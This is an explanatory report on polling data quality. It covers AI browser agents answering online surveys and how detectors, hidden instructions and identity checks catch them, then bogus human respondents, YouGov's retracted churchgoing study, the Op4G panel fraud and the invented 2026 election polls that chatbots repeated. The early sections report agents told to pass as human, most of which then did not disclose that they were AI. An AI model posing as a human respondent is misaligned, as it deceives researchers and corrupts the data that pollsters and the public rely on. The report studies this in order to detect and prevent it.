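Other checks look at how a respondent behaves on the page. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, sent nine agent setups through a survey 40 times each and compared them with 3,242 people on Prolific. Three setups used a freely downloadable model and free software to operate the browser, four were commercial products, and two combined a commercial model with the free software. Every setup failed at least one of the survey's 16 pass-or-fail checks, but no single check reliably caught all nine. A tick box that people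 could not see came closest, catching every setup at least once, but it caught one of them in only 3% of its runs. Google's reCAPTCHA, which scores how human a visitor seems, flagged two of the commercial agents in every run and three other setups in none. One hidden instruction caught all five setups that used the free browser software in every run, but never caught the commercial products.

The team found that free-text answers separated agents from people better than response times or ratings did. They turned each answer into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning and measured the standardised distance between the average agent and the average person. This distance was about 21 for the open setups and 16 for the commercial ones. Part of the advantage comes from the measure, which adds up differences over all 1,024 numbers, whereas a response time is a single number. Text would therefore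 show a larger distance even if each of its numbers differed no more than response times did. If the differences were spread evenly, a distance of 16 to 21 would amount to half to two thirds of a standard deviation per number.

A difference between averages also doesn't show which respondents are agents. ASURRE's results for free text are less encouraging, probably because its detectors had to judge one respondent at a time and its agents were copying real people. A polling firm might therefore know that a batch of answers contains some from agents without knowing which respondents to remove.

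The simplest check is to ask respondents whether they are AI or used it, and this works on agents whose makers have trained them to be honest. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three commercial browser agents to complete their survey. Google's Gemini refused all 90 times. Anthropic's Claude refused every time the survey asked for human answers only, though it completed more than half of its other runs. In 61 of the 63 surveys that Claude and Perplexity completed, the agent reported that AI had helped to fill them in. But when Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues instructed their agents to pass as human, only one of the nine setups regularly disclosed that it was AI, in 40% of its runs.

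Deterring people from answering surveys with AI is difficult. In Xu and Malkin's experiment on Prolific, suspected AI use was 8% among participants who were not asked to promise to avoid AI and zero among those who were, but each group had only 50 people, so the difference could be chance. When they blocked copying and pasting on MTurk, suspected AI use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29% of the responses were now worthless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

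### How far to trust a flag

Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI respondents (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of people (its specificity), and a pollster applies it to 10,000 responses. If 1% come from AI, there are 100 AI respondents, and the detector flags 95 of them. But there are also 9,900 people, and it wrongly flags 5% of those, or 495. Of the 590 flags, only 16% are correct. If 30% of the responses come from AI, the detector flags 2,850 of the 3,000 AI respondents and 350 of the 7,000 people, so 89% of the flags are correct. In general, if p is the share of AI respondents,

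share of flags that are correct = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

If a detector catches 95% of AI agents and wrongly flags 5% of people, its usefulness depends on how many of the responses come from agents. In a survey of 10,000 responses where agents write 1%, deleting every flagged response removes 495 people and only 95 agents, because there are so many more people to flag by mistake. If agents write 30%, deletion removes 350 people and 2,850 agents, which is clearly worthwhile, although the 150 agents it misses still make up 2.2% of the remaining responses.

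For the same reason, the share of responses flagged can be a misleading measure of how many AI wrote. This detector flags 5.9% of responses when the true rate is 1%, and it would flag 5% if there were no AI at all. The true rate equals the share flagged minus the false-alarm rate, all divided by the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. On Chen and colleagues' best platform, 6% failed. With a false-alarm rate of 2.4% and the generous assumption that the tests catch every agent, the formula gives a true rate of 3.7%, so nearly four in ten of those who failed would be people. On their worst platform, almost all of the failures would be AI, unless people online fail much more often than people in person.

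*Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) compared Prolific's tool with several common checks, using the same five agents as the validation test. The table below shows four of those checks and the 95% detector from the example. The last two columns give the formula's results for each.

| Check | AI respondents caught | People wrongly flagged | Correct flags if 1% are AI | Correct flags if 30% are AI |
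|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example detector | 95% | 5% | 16% | 89% |
| Mouse movements | 94% | 4% | 19% | 91% |
| reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 7% | 12% | 85% |
| Altered visual illusions | 100% | 29% | 3% | 60% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% | 2% | 49% |

The visual illusions caught every agent, but if 1% of respondents were agents, 97 of every 100 flags would fall on real people. Prolific also offers a separate check for AI-written free text. Gordon reports that 98.7% of its flags were correct and that it mistakenly flagged 0.6% of honest answers. The share of correct flags depends on how common AI use is, so the 98.7% from his test sample cannot hold everywhere. With the same false-alarm rate, even a check that missed nothing would be right at most 63% of the time where 1% of answers involve AI, and at most 94% where 9% do, as in Asher and colleagues' studies. The check also covers only free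 text, and 53% of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved a fixed kind of answer, such as a choice or a rating.

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a 2022 paper by Webb and Tangney took poor answers as a sign of bots and so reported that fewer than 3% of the questionnaire responses in its sample came from humans. Later papers dispute this and attribute most of the poor answers to people.

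Outsiders may soon have better error rates for detectors. Conference slides hosted by the market-research publisher Quirk's (2026) describe a blind contest in which some teams submit agents and others submit detectors. The test mixes 500 people with 500 runs of each agent, and judges at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hold the answer key. This would largely answer Westwood's objection. However, the scoring gives equal weight to catching agents and to not flagging real people, while in a panel with 1% agents, people outnumber agents 99 to 1.

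### Identity checks and the people they shut out

Defenders of online panels can rely less on their argument that running an agent costs more than a survey pays. The three open setups that Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues tested ran on one desktop computer with a high-end graphics card, and their only running cost was electricity. The others cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey, and all but the most expensive cost $0.60 or less. People earned £0.75 for the same survey. These figures leave out the computer and setup time, so they don't prove that anyone could make a living this way. But with running costs this low, panels depend more on their rules about who may have an account.

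Panel firms have tightened their identity checks. CloudResearch requires members of its Connect panel to show a government identity document and match it with a selfie, but concedes that an AI agent with a stolen identity could still get in. Prolific uses what its chief executive, Bradley, calls bank-grade identity verification, and promises to refund twice the cost of any response found to come from an agent. Verasight asks for a phone number with a major US carrier and checks members against public records.

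Each requirement also keeps out some real people. Someone without a current passport or driving licence can't pass a document check, and a recent immigrant may not appear in public records. Others could pass but don't want to send a survey company a photograph of their passport. Many surveys ask about illness, drug use or politics, and people are more likely to answer frankly if they believe nobody can link the answers to their name. The other defences also intrude on privacy. CloudResearch analyses session recordings, mouse movements and typing rhythm. Rilla, Werner and colleagues rate spoken or webcam answers as effective but note privacy concerns, and Xu and Malkin would use screen recording only as a last resort.

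Whether an identity check improves a poll depends on how many respondents are AI agents. In a hypothetical panel whose real members split evenly on a question, if agents make up 1% of respondents and all answer yes, the poll is off by half a point. Suppose a check stops every agent but also drives away a tenth of the real members, 70% of whom would have answered yes. Among those who stay, 47.8% answer yes, so the poll is off by 2.2 points the other way. In this example, the check makes the poll less accurate unless agents exceed about 4.4% of respondents. If agents made up 30%, the error without the check would be 15 points, much larger than the 2.2-point error with it. Weighting might correct part of the error caused by losing real members.

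Survey questions that screen out AI can also exclude blind people. One experiment in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* removed the written descriptions attached to pictures on a survey page. Agents that could read only text then chose the right picture far less often, and scored close to chance on the attention check. But blind people's screen-reading software relies on the same descriptions. The protection is also temporary, since a model that could see the pictures lost much less accuracy.

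An identity check does not stop a genuine member from using a chatbot. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions, with a payment decision on record, to studies whose instructions visibly banned AI. The researchers running those studies approved and paid for all 60. Sehgal and colleagues suggest following each member's record across many studies, because a few people account for most of the assisted submissions. Removing the 21 heaviest users would have cut the rate of assisted submissions from 1% to 0.4%. To find such users, a platform would have to keep a long record of how each member behaves, which members would also have to accept.

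## Paid human respondents who answer falsely

Opt-in panels had bogus respondents long before AI. These respondents have a reason to rush, because members can take as many surveys as they like and get the same reward whether or not their answers are true. Many also say yes wherever they can, because surveys meant for users of a product or recipients of a benefit tend to end early for people who say no.

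Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, cites Pew's 2021 comparison of random panels and opt-in samples. In the opt-in samples, 8% of respondents answered yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1% to 2% in the random panels. Many of the questions were about uncommon things, so virtually nobody answering truthfully would have said yes to ten.

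### Rare behaviours and small groups

Suppose that a share b of the respondents is bogus, that a share y of those bogus respondents says yes to a question, and that the true rate among everyone else is t. Then

measured rate = (1 − b) × t + b × y

and the error is b × (y − t), which is largest when the truth is far from what bogus respondents say.

Suppose 50 people in a sample of 1,000 say yes to every question. If 2% of the other 950 do the thing the survey asks about, there are 19 honest yeses and 50 false ones, so the survey gives a rate of 6.9%, more than three times the true one. Nearly three quarters of the people who appear to do it don't. If half the population does it, the same 50 people move the result from 50% to 52.5%, which few readers would notice. A larger sample doesn't help, because the share of bogus respondents stays the same.

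False answers have probably produced some alarming findings. In December 2023 a poll by *The Economist* and YouGov suggested that one in five young Americans thinks the Holocaust is a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) calls that result almost certainly wrong, and Pew could not reproduce it when it asked its own random panel. In another Pew study, 12% of young opt-in respondents claimed to be licensed to pilot a nuclear submarine, compared with 1% of those aged 65 and over.

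Young people stand out in both examples because bogus respondents disproportionately say that they are young or Hispanic. Mercer suggests two reasons. Researchers are keen to find members of those groups, so people who claim to belong qualify for more surveys. US surveys also often ask about Hispanic origin as a yes-or-no question, so people who answer yes to everything are recorded as Hispanic. The page layout may contribute too. In Pew's 2024 questionnaire, the menu of birth years began at 2006, so anyone who picked the first entry was recorded as 18.

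If all 50 bogus respondents in the example say they are Hispanic, and 150 of the honest ones really are, the survey records 200 people as Hispanic. Three of the 150 do the rare thing and the 50 bogus respondents claim to, so the rate among Hispanic respondents is 26.5%. The rate among the other 800 people is the correct 2%, so the results show a large difference between two groups that don't differ. Real surveys are less extreme, but in the 2021 comparison 15% of opt-in respondents under 30 and 19% of Hispanic ones said yes to at least 10 questions. The average error for these groups was nearly twice the error for all adults.

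### Three ways of removing them

Pollsters have long excluded people who finish too fast or give the same answer all the way down the page. Pew and others have found that these checks miss most bogus respondents, so Mercer tested three newer ones. Between 14 and 19 November 2024, just after the US presidential election, Pew surveyed 11,114 opt-in respondents, recruited through CloudResearch from an online marketplace. Pew let everyone finish, so Mercer could work out what the results would have been after each check.

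The first screen was a set of four trap questions, to which the true answer is almost certainly no. About 6% of respondents said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had made up, 9% said they had received payments in 2023 from a government railway agency that closed in 1920, 8% said they had served on a Polar-class icebreaker, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. Dropping everyone who answered yes to at least one question removed 1,963 people, or 18%. Westwood's AI agent never answered that it had been to the moon, so these traps would probably miss an AI respondent.

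The second was Sentry, a prescreening service that CloudResearch sells. It asks a few questions before the survey starts and checks the respondent's device, location and browser. Nearly half of the sample, 5,369 people, failed. Of those, 70% had given a poor answer to a written question and 47% had said yes too readily.

Voter-file matching, the third screen, is mostly a tool of campaign pollsters. They ask for a name and address, look for the person in a commercial database of nearly all registered voters, and drop anyone they can't find. Only 49% of Pew's respondents agreed to give their details, and Pew found 73% of those in the database. That left 3,977 people, so this screen removed 64% of the sample.

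Nobody knows which of the 11,114 were bogus, so Mercer could not count correct and mistaken removals. Mercer instead compared signs of careless answering before and after each screen. One sign is saying yes to nearly everything, and another is the effect of answer order. Respondents chose the statement that undocumented immigrants should not be allowed to stay legally 43% of the time when it came first and 34% when it came second. If everyone read the question carefully, the two figures would be about the same.

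| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | none | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Same, ages 18–29 | 10% | 2% or less | 4% | 25% |
| Average effect of answer order, 13 questions | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| 2024 presidential vote | tie | Harris +3 | Harris +6 | Harris +7 |

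The trap questions worked about as well as Sentry on the first two signs and removed far fewer people. Sentry was a little better at removing useless written answers, but it may have turned away many honest respondents. About a third of the whole sample failed Sentry's written question, while Pew judged only 12% of the written answers in the main survey to be problematic. The two standards differ, though, because Sentry also looks for text that a program has pasted in.

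Matching did harm because the people who refused to give their names were the more careful ones. Only 3% of them said yes to at least 10 questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. A person who says yes to everything will probably say yes to that request too, while someone who reads it may hesitate to give a survey company a home address. Looking people up in the database did not help, since the share was still 12% among those Pew found there. Some bogus respondents had evidently given the details of a real voter, possibly someone else. Matching also drops people who have never registered to vote, however honest they are. The real members who leave a panel because of its identity checks may therefore be among its best.

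All three screens moved the poll further from the election result. Before any screening, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris each had 48%, and Trump won by about two points. Two errors had been offsetting each other: genuine opt-in respondents favoured Harris more than the electorate did, while respondents who said yes to nearly everything favoured Trump by 30 points. For example, if a tenth of respondents are bogus and favour Trump by 30 points, and the rest favour Harris by 3.3 points, the poll shows a tie. Removing the bogus tenth leaves Harris ahead by 3.3 points.

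In the 2021 comparison, bogus respondents who said yes to nearly everything claimed to have voted for Joe Biden in 2020, by margins of 34 to 51 points. Mercer thinks many of them simply name the winner. Before an election there is no winner to name, so pollsters can't assume that false answers will lean the same way in a forecast.

This explanation fits the trap questions and Sentry better than it fits matching. Matching moved the poll furthest towards Harris, although it raised the share of people who say yes to everything, which should have helped Trump. It probably removed many genuine Trump voters, who may have been less willing to identify themselves.

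Screening also made reported turnout less accurate. Without it, 84% of those who said they were registered claimed to have voted, compared with a better estimate of 77%, and both the trap questions and Sentry raised the figure to 87%. Bogus respondents tend to choose answers near the top of a list, and "I did not vote" came first, so their answers had offset part of the usual overstatement of turnout. A pollster who judged a screen only by whether it brought the results closer to the election would have kept the bogus respondents.

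Only about 1% of the written answers in Pew's survey looked AI-generated, a few of them because they contained phrases such as "As an AI". Mercer notes that subtler ones may have escaped detection. Another 11% were bad in ways that predate AI, including random typing, praise for a product nobody had mentioned, and "Pizza" in reply to a question about what politicians should know. Pew ran the survey before browser agents were widely available, so these proportions may have changed since.

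### Britain's "Quiet Revival"

A marketplace sample with no quotas is one of the cheaper ways to run a poll. YouGov instead runs its own panel and follows each member over time, and Westwood still names it among the pollsters he trusts. But in March 2026 it had to disown one of its most widely reported British surveys.

The Bible Society, a Christian charity, published *The Quiet Revival* in April 2025. YouGov had surveyed 19,000 adults in England and Wales for the society in 2018 and 13,000 in 2024. The share who went to church at least once a month appeared to rise from 8% to 12%, an increase of more than two million people. According to Christian Today's *Signs of 'quiet revival' in the UK should encourage the Church*, the share rose from 4% to 16% among people aged 18 to 24 and from 4% to 21% among young men.

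Surveys that pick people at random from a list of postal addresses did not show this. The main one is British Social Attitudes, which the research institute NatCen runs every year.

| Goes to church at least monthly | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov for the Bible Society, all adults | 8% | 12% |
| British Social Attitudes, all adults | 12% | 9% |
| YouGov for the Bible Society, ages 18–24 | 4% | 16% |
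| British Social Attitudes, ages 18–34 | 8% | 6% |

The two series disagree even about 2018, a year for which nobody suspects fraud. British Social Attitudes then interviewed people in their homes, but it moved mostly online in 2020. Some people may claim more churchgoing to an interviewer than on a web page, so the change may explain part of the fall from 12% to 9%. Comparing only the later years avoids this problem. NatCen's *No revival in sight* (2026) puts weekly attendance at Christian services among under-35s at 3% in 2021, 4% in 2025, and no more than 5% in any year between. The survey had 736 respondents aged 18 to 34 in 2024, so it could easily miss a change of one or two percentage points, but not a tripling.

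Head counts in churches don't depend on survey respondents telling the truth. *Only 4 in 100 under-35s attend church regularly* (Humanists UK, 2026) reproduces the Church of England's preliminary figures, in which average weekly attendance fell from 854,000 in 2019 to 707,000 in 2025. Humanists UK campaigned against the Bible Society's claim of two million new churchgoers, but the counts are the Church's own. They cover one denomination, so they can't rule out growth in others. Even so, two million is about twice the number of the Church of England's regular worshippers, and it would be strange if all the new churchgoers had gone to other churches.

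In January 2026, Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* described the conflict between opt-in and random surveys and named bogus respondents as a possible cause. It lists several other opt-in surveys, many of them commissioned by Christian organisations, that found young British adults to be unusually religious. In YouGov's own tracking, belief in God among 18- to 24-year-olds nearly tripled, from 16% in mid-2021 to 45% in January 2025. The agreement among these surveys is weak corroboration if bogus respondents tend to claim to be young and to say yes, because all of the surveys would then share the same error. Pew also notes that the full datasets from the random surveys are public but those from the opt-in surveys are not, so outside researchers could not check the opt-in data for suspicious respondents.

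The Bible Society at first defended the survey, and its spokesperson told the Christian Post that YouGov was "meticulous in controlling for bias" (*Surveys showing Christian resurgence among young adults in UK may be 'misleading'*, 2026). YouGov had earlier attributed the conflict with another survey to differences in design and weighting. It then re-examined the 2024 data with newer tools and found fraudulent respondents in the groups that the survey had emphasised, enough to make "a few points difference to the key result". In *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study*, YouGov accepted full responsibility and explained that staff had not properly applied some of the available anti-fraud measures. The Bible Society withdrew the report on 26 March 2026.

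The survey's quotas made the problem worse. Because religious practice varies a lot between ethnic groups, YouGov had set a quota for each combination of age and ethnicity to get enough young people from minorities. Few genuine panel members fit that description, but fraudsters claim to because they expect more invitations and rewards. False accounts could therefore easily fill those quotas.

If churchgoing had not changed and every bogus respondent claimed to go monthly, the formula for bogus answers implies that they would need to make up 4.3% of the sample to turn 8% into 12%. To turn 4% into 21% among young men, they would need to be 18% of that group, or 37% if only half of the bogus respondents claimed to go. These shares are high but not impossible for a hard-to-fill quota, given that Pew's trap questions caught 18% of a whole sample. Respondents could have made the claim without intending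 to if the answers appeared in the order that YouGov gave to Humanists UK, which began with "daily" and "a few times a week". Anyone clicking near the top would then have counted as a regular churchgoer. YouGov has given no corrected estimate and says it can't measure the full effect, because some of its newer checks don't work on old data. Its statement did not mention AI. The Bible Society's chief executive, Paul Williams, said the tools that failed were ones that catch people who live outside the survey area, answer at random or fill in the form repeatedly.

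Williams blames YouGov entirely. The society says it repeatedly asked YouGov about the method over 15 months and was reassured each time, and YouGov agrees that its client had no access to the fraud checks. David Voas, a social scientist at University College London, thinks the society is also responsible. Religion News Service's *UK’s Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival* (2026) quotes him calling the findings "too good to be true". He has a point, since a fivefold rise among young men in six years was a reason to check the findings against a random-sample survey before publishing, and British Social Attitudes was available.

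The society still believes that something has changed. In an interview for Psephizo's *What has happened to the Quiet Revival?*, Williams said that losing the data did not make the broad story wrong, and pointed to record Bible sales and a 21% rise in 2024 in Catholic baptisms of people over seven. Bogus respondents can't affect such counts, but the counts are small beside two million people. The Baptist Union's increase, which Williams called unprecedented in recent times, was 800 baptisms. In a follow-up report, the society also argues that young people who call themselves Christian are more likely than older ones to practise. NatCen finds that this was already true before the pandemic, when monthly attendance was seven points higher among Christians under 35 than among those over 55. The gap has been six points since.

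YouGov agreed to run the survey again in 2026, and the society was looking for firms to run random-sample surveys alongside it. Williams expected to publish the results around October, but they do not seem to have appeared by early December.

### When the panel company does the cheating

Fraudsters deceived YouGov, but at Op4G, a survey company in New Hampshire, managers organised the deception themselves. The company's name stood for "Opinions for Good", and panel members could share their rewards with a charity. In a *Plea Agreement* (2025) filed in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, Ryan Stoudt, a former sales executive, accepted an account of what the government would have proved at trial.

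From about 2014 the conspirators paid employees, relatives and friends, whom they called "ants", to take the same surveys repeatedly while posing as different people. The ants lived in the United States, Serbia, India, Brazil and elsewhere, and each had an identification number and a spreadsheet of links. Managers emailed them instructions on how to answer the screening questions and get past clients' checks, such as rules against repeated answers from one internet address. Sometimes the company mixed the ants' answers with real ones. In March 2020 Stoudt sent round a survey for adults with psoriasis or psoriatic arthritis who took a particular class of drug. It paid $6, took two or three minutes, and had no questions that needed written answers, which might have given an ant away.

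In 2018 the conspirators began moving the business to a second company, Slice. The false answers helped generate about 90% of the two companies' revenue over six years, and the companies billed more than $10 million for work that contained them. The clients included Google and a children's hospital, according to WZID's *Rye man pleads guilty in multi-million dollar fraud scheme*. Prosecutors charged eight people in 2025, and at least three have pleaded guilty.

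Kristen Tripphahn joined Op4G as chief operating officer in 2022, discovered the fraud within months and reported it, according to Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026). The clients' checks had not ended the scheme. A similar company today could replace the paid human respondents with AI ones at a few cents each. The identity checks that keep an outsider from opening hundreds of panel accounts would not stop it, because the company would run those checks itself.

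Several universities and hospitals had bought data from Op4G, and some of their researchers are still working out what to do with it. In June 2026 a cancer journal retracted a 2023 study of how social media supports young adults with cancer. The researchers could not establish whether their data were false, but they no longer trusted their conclusions. David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, had hired Op4G in 2020 for a survey on mindfulness. An FBI agent told him that some of the company's data were genuine, but that there was no way to know how much of his data was genuine. He discarded it all and collected new data. The numbers changed slightly, but the main findings held.

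## Invented polls in the 2026 US elections

In the summer and autumn of 2026, two self-described polling firms, Median Strategies and Wedgewood Polls, published made-up election results. Unlike Op4G, which had people filling in its questionnaires, they had no respondents, human or AI, though Wedgewood insists that one of its polls was real. Median lasted about two weeks and fooled a mayor's campaign. Wedgewood lasted four months and got into several of the polling averages that newsrooms and forecasters rely on.

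### Median Strategies

Median appeared online in early August, promising "Trustworthy polling, rebuilt", and posted three polls, covering the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin, the Nevada governor's race and the Los Angeles mayoral election.

The Wisconsin poll had Francesca Hong more than 20 points ahead. On 11 August she lost narrowly to David Crowley, and Median conceded that "we got Wisconsin wrong", according to The Daily Beast's *Polling Firm Reveals Bonkers Reason for Shutdown*. An invented poll that stays close to published polls will be no less accurate than they are, so the error did not expose the fraud. A genuine poll by State Navigate, which finished interviewing five days before the primary, had made the same error, with Hong ahead by 44% to 22%. Morris (2026), a polling analyst, checked State Navigate's raw files and ruled out a data-processing mistake.

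The Los Angeles poll showed the mayor, Karen Bass, almost 12 points ahead of Nithya Raman, a city councillor. It was three pages long and had one sentence on method, as NOTUS's *Fake Poll Showing LA Mayor Karen Bass Leading Was a ‘Social Experiment’* notes. Bass shared it on social media as evidence that her campaign was gaining momentum. The California Post covered it, and Mountain View Voice's *A fake poll fooled the LA mayor's campaign* (2026) reports that it also fooled several local television and radio stations.

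Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet (2026) report in *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* that three poll aggregators, the *New York Times*, Real Clear Politics and FiftyPlusOne, all left out Median's polls. FiftyPlusOne is a small aggregator that Morris and other former staff of the closed site FiveThirtyEight started about a year ago. Its head of research, Mary Radcliffe, noticed that the Wisconsin release did not say where Median had got its list of voters or which company had done some of the interviewing. She asked, and Median didn't reply. The *Times* excluded the polls because Median had not explained who ran the firm or how it worked.

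Median withdrew the polls on 17 August, after a *Los Angeles Times* reporter asked to speak to its pollster, and described the project as a "short-term social experiment" in how unverified polls spread. Bass's campaign deleted its post. The University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies says *The Guardian* later traced the scheme to one person.

Roth Smith (2026), in *How Wedgewood's sham polls fooled the media*, reports widespread suspicion that both firms wanted to move betting markets, but calls their motives murky. On Kalshi, the price of a Bass victory rose from about 63 to 65 cents within 15 minutes of Median's post. On Polymarket, a rival, about twenty accounts traded thousands of contracts in Bass's favour six minutes after the news went out on social media, in a market where the typical trade that week had been under $10. The poll was public by then, so these may have been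 ordinary bettors reacting to it, and Median denied that anyone involved held a position.

### Wedgewood's four months in the averages

Wedgewood first appeared in June with a poll of the Louisiana Senate primary. Both the *Times* and FiftyPlusOne questioned the firm before listing its results. Wedgewood named its pollsters to the *Times* and described its sampling, weighting and funding. It told FiftyPlusOne that a Republican, Jack Sims, and a Democrat, Andrew Prater, ran the firm. FiftyPlusOne confirmed independently that Sims had worked for other pollsters and found nothing unusual in the method Wedgewood described. In *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data*, Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026) say they had no reason for suspicion at that stage, because pollsters often leave a firm, start their own and pay for a few surveys to build a reputation.

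Real Clear Politics did keep Wedgewood out. Clement (2026), in *Another fraudulent pollster is out of business*, quotes its reasons: the firm had no track record, a "placeholder-style" website, no staff directory and no social media history. These tests would also have kept out an honest newcomer, and a patient fraudster could pass most of them.

Nate Silver's election forecast generally took its midterm polls from the *Times*'s feed and did not usually screen them again, according to EconoTimes' *Fake Poll Case Raises Questions About U.S. Poll Trackers* (2026). The aggregators VoteHub and Decision Desk HQ also listed Wedgewood. LoGiurato (2026) found in *The Polling Pretenders* that Wedgewood's numbers went into averages used by CBS News, NewsNation and The Hill. Outlets including Newsweek, Breitbart and the Washington Examiner published individual polls.

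A poll that differs from the others by d points shifts a simple average of k polls by d/k. Westwood's simulated attacker had to place false answers in five real polls to move an average of ten by about one point. One invented poll that is ten points off moves the average by the same amount, without any panel accounts. In an average of only three polls, it causes a shift of more than three points.

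Wedgewood's polls seem to have had very little effect on the general-election averages. Silver said that removing them left his averages and forecasts basically unchanged, probably because there were many other polls and Wedgewood's figures were not far from them.

The only person to report harm was a candidate in a primary, and primaries have fewer polls. Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator, dropped out of a Democratic primary this summer. She says that after a Wedgewood poll in late June put her in single digits, her fundraising "dried up" and reporters began calling to ask whether she would quit (Greenwood, 2026, *'It's Misinformation'*). She may have been losing ground anyway, and nobody can now tell how much the poll contributed.

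### What was wrong with the data file

FiftyPlusOne had received tips about Wedgewood before, but in mid-October a trusted source sent one with evidence. FiftyPlusOne therefore asked Wedgewood for the raw data behind its newest poll, which put Cindy Hyde-Smith, a Republican senator from Mississippi, only four points ahead. Wedgewood had released the poll a few hours after a well-known forecasting group unexpectedly rated the race as slightly more competitive. Wedgewood sent the file on 15 October.

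The sample was suspiciously clean. Opt-in samples usually need heavy weighting, and pollsters measure how much with the design effect, the factor by which unequal weights increase the variance of a result. If each group makes up a share s of the sample and a share t of the population, then

design effect = sum over all groups of t²/s

A sample that is 80% women and 20% men, weighted to half and half, has a design effect of 0.25/0.8 + 0.25/0.2, or 1.56, so 1,000 interviews are only as precise as 640 unweighted ones. Wedgewood's file had a design effect of 1.18, compared with 2.4 for validated voters in the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey. Quotas can produce a design effect as low as 1.18, but Wedgewood had said that it set none.

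Wedgewood claimed to have used Pollfish, a platform that recruits people through web advertisements, reward sites and mobile games. FiftyPlusOne paid Pollfish $900 for 600 interviews in Mississippi with the same questionnaire, only to see what a real Pollfish file looked like.

| | Wedgewood's file | FiftyPlusOne's own Pollfish survey |
|---|---|---|
| White and Black respondents, before weighting | 67% and 31% | 48% and 48% |
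| Respondent ID numbers | all nine digits, no hyphens | nine or ten digits, about half with a hyphen in front |
| Transaction numbers | unrelated to the time of completion | rise almost exactly with the time of completion |

The transaction number appears to count every interview Pollfish has conducted, for any client, so people who finish later should have higher numbers. In Wedgewood's file, the numbers were unrelated to the finishing times. Pollfish confirmed how both columns normally behave, and a third pollster's file showed the same pattern as FiftyPlusOne's.

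If half of all Pollfish IDs begin with a hyphen, the chance that 511 respondents in a row have none is (1/2)⁵¹¹, or about 10⁻¹⁵⁴. FiftyPlusOne estimated the chance that all 511 IDs would have nine digits at below 10⁻¹⁷⁰. These probabilities rule out luck but not every innocent explanation, since a pollster who had renumbered respondents to protect their privacy might produce a similar file. The mismatch therefore warranted an explanation, and on 20 October FiftyPlusOne gave Wedgewood until midnight to provide one.

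Wedgewood posted a statement admitting that it had no real data behind the "vast majority" of its releases. It called them a test of how easily a fabricated pollster could gain credibility, and unfairly accused the aggregators it had lied to of failing to vet it. It said the exception was a crowdfunded poll in Nebraska, to which Zachary Donnini of VoteHub had given some of his own money because he wanted to support young pollsters.

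It is hard to believe either firm's claim that it was running an experiment. Each confessed only when someone was about to expose it, and Wedgewood had been asking the public for money.

The *Times*, FiftyPlusOne and Silver removed the Wedgewood polls. Decision Desk HQ deleted 17, while Axios had counted 15 on the *Times* tracker.

### Whether AI made the numbers

It is not publicly known whether AI helped produce either firm's figures. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) places Median's confession amid an "AI-enabled flood" of fabricated content, but that phrase describes the wider situation, not how Median produced its figures. Someone could invent three pages of percentages without a language model, and anyone who can write a short program could generate a file of 511 made-up respondents.

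The people who caught Wedgewood think AI has made such frauds easier. Morris (2026), in *A troubling trend of fake polls*, says that AI tools make it trivial for a young coder to fabricate a press release, headline results and crosstabs, the tables that break results down by age, sex or race. FiftyPlusOne wrote after the Wedgewood affair that fraudsters can now produce documentation that looks as good as a legitimate firm's. This is plausible, and chatbots are also good at answering the kind of technical questions that aggregators ask. But this only describes what a forger could do, and Wedgewood's representatives, who claimed to have worked in polling before, may not have needed AI.

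Invented polls are older than chatbots. In 2010 the left-leaning blog Daily Kos accused its own pollster, Research 2000, of supplying fraudulent data. Morris says the firm faked a daily tracker of President Obama's approval for more than a year. Research 2000's president insisted at the time that the firm had conducted every poll properly, according to Poynter's *Daily Kos accuses Research 2000 of fabricating or manipulating poll data*. In *Fake polls not new*, Gelman (2017) recalls a poll that may never have existed, although a consulting firm promoted it and the *Wall Street Journal* mentioned it. He first wrote about it in 2008.

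### The figures in chatbots' answers

AI's part in spreading the numbers is much better documented. Since 24 July, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had been asking six AI products and ordinary Google Search common voter questions about 63 competitive midterm races. After the confession, it searched the 151,872 answers it had collected and found 869, covering 15 races, that quoted a Wedgewood poll (*Fake Polls, Misleading AI Answers*, 2026). Such answers appeared on 83 of the 85 days on which it collected data.

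| Service | Answers quoting a Wedgewood poll |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 298 |
| ChatGPT | 258 |
| Claude | 147 |
| Perplexity | 79 |
| Google Search | 41 |
| Google AI Mode | 33 |
| Gemini | 13 |

The 869 answers are only 0.6% of the total, but that total includes answers about 48 races in which Wedgewood's numbers never appeared. In the Georgia races, 34 of 122 answers presented a Wedgewood poll as the latest one. None of the answers the group reviewed questioned the pollster.

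No answer cited Wedgewood's own website. The answers cited aggregators, most often 270toWin (481 answers) and Pollsmax (465), while 261 cited RealClearPolling and 97 cited FiftyPlusOne itself. Real Clear Politics says its polling pages never included Wedgewood, so a voter who followed a link there might not find the poll. An answer can cite several sites, so these counts show which sites the services consulted but not which one supplied the false number.

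The chatbots made the same mistake as the *Times*. Nobody had withdrawn the polls before 20 October, and a service that repeats what respectable aggregators list will repeat their mistakes. How long it keeps repeating them after a withdrawal matters more, but the nonprofit's count doesn't show this because it ends on the day of the confession.

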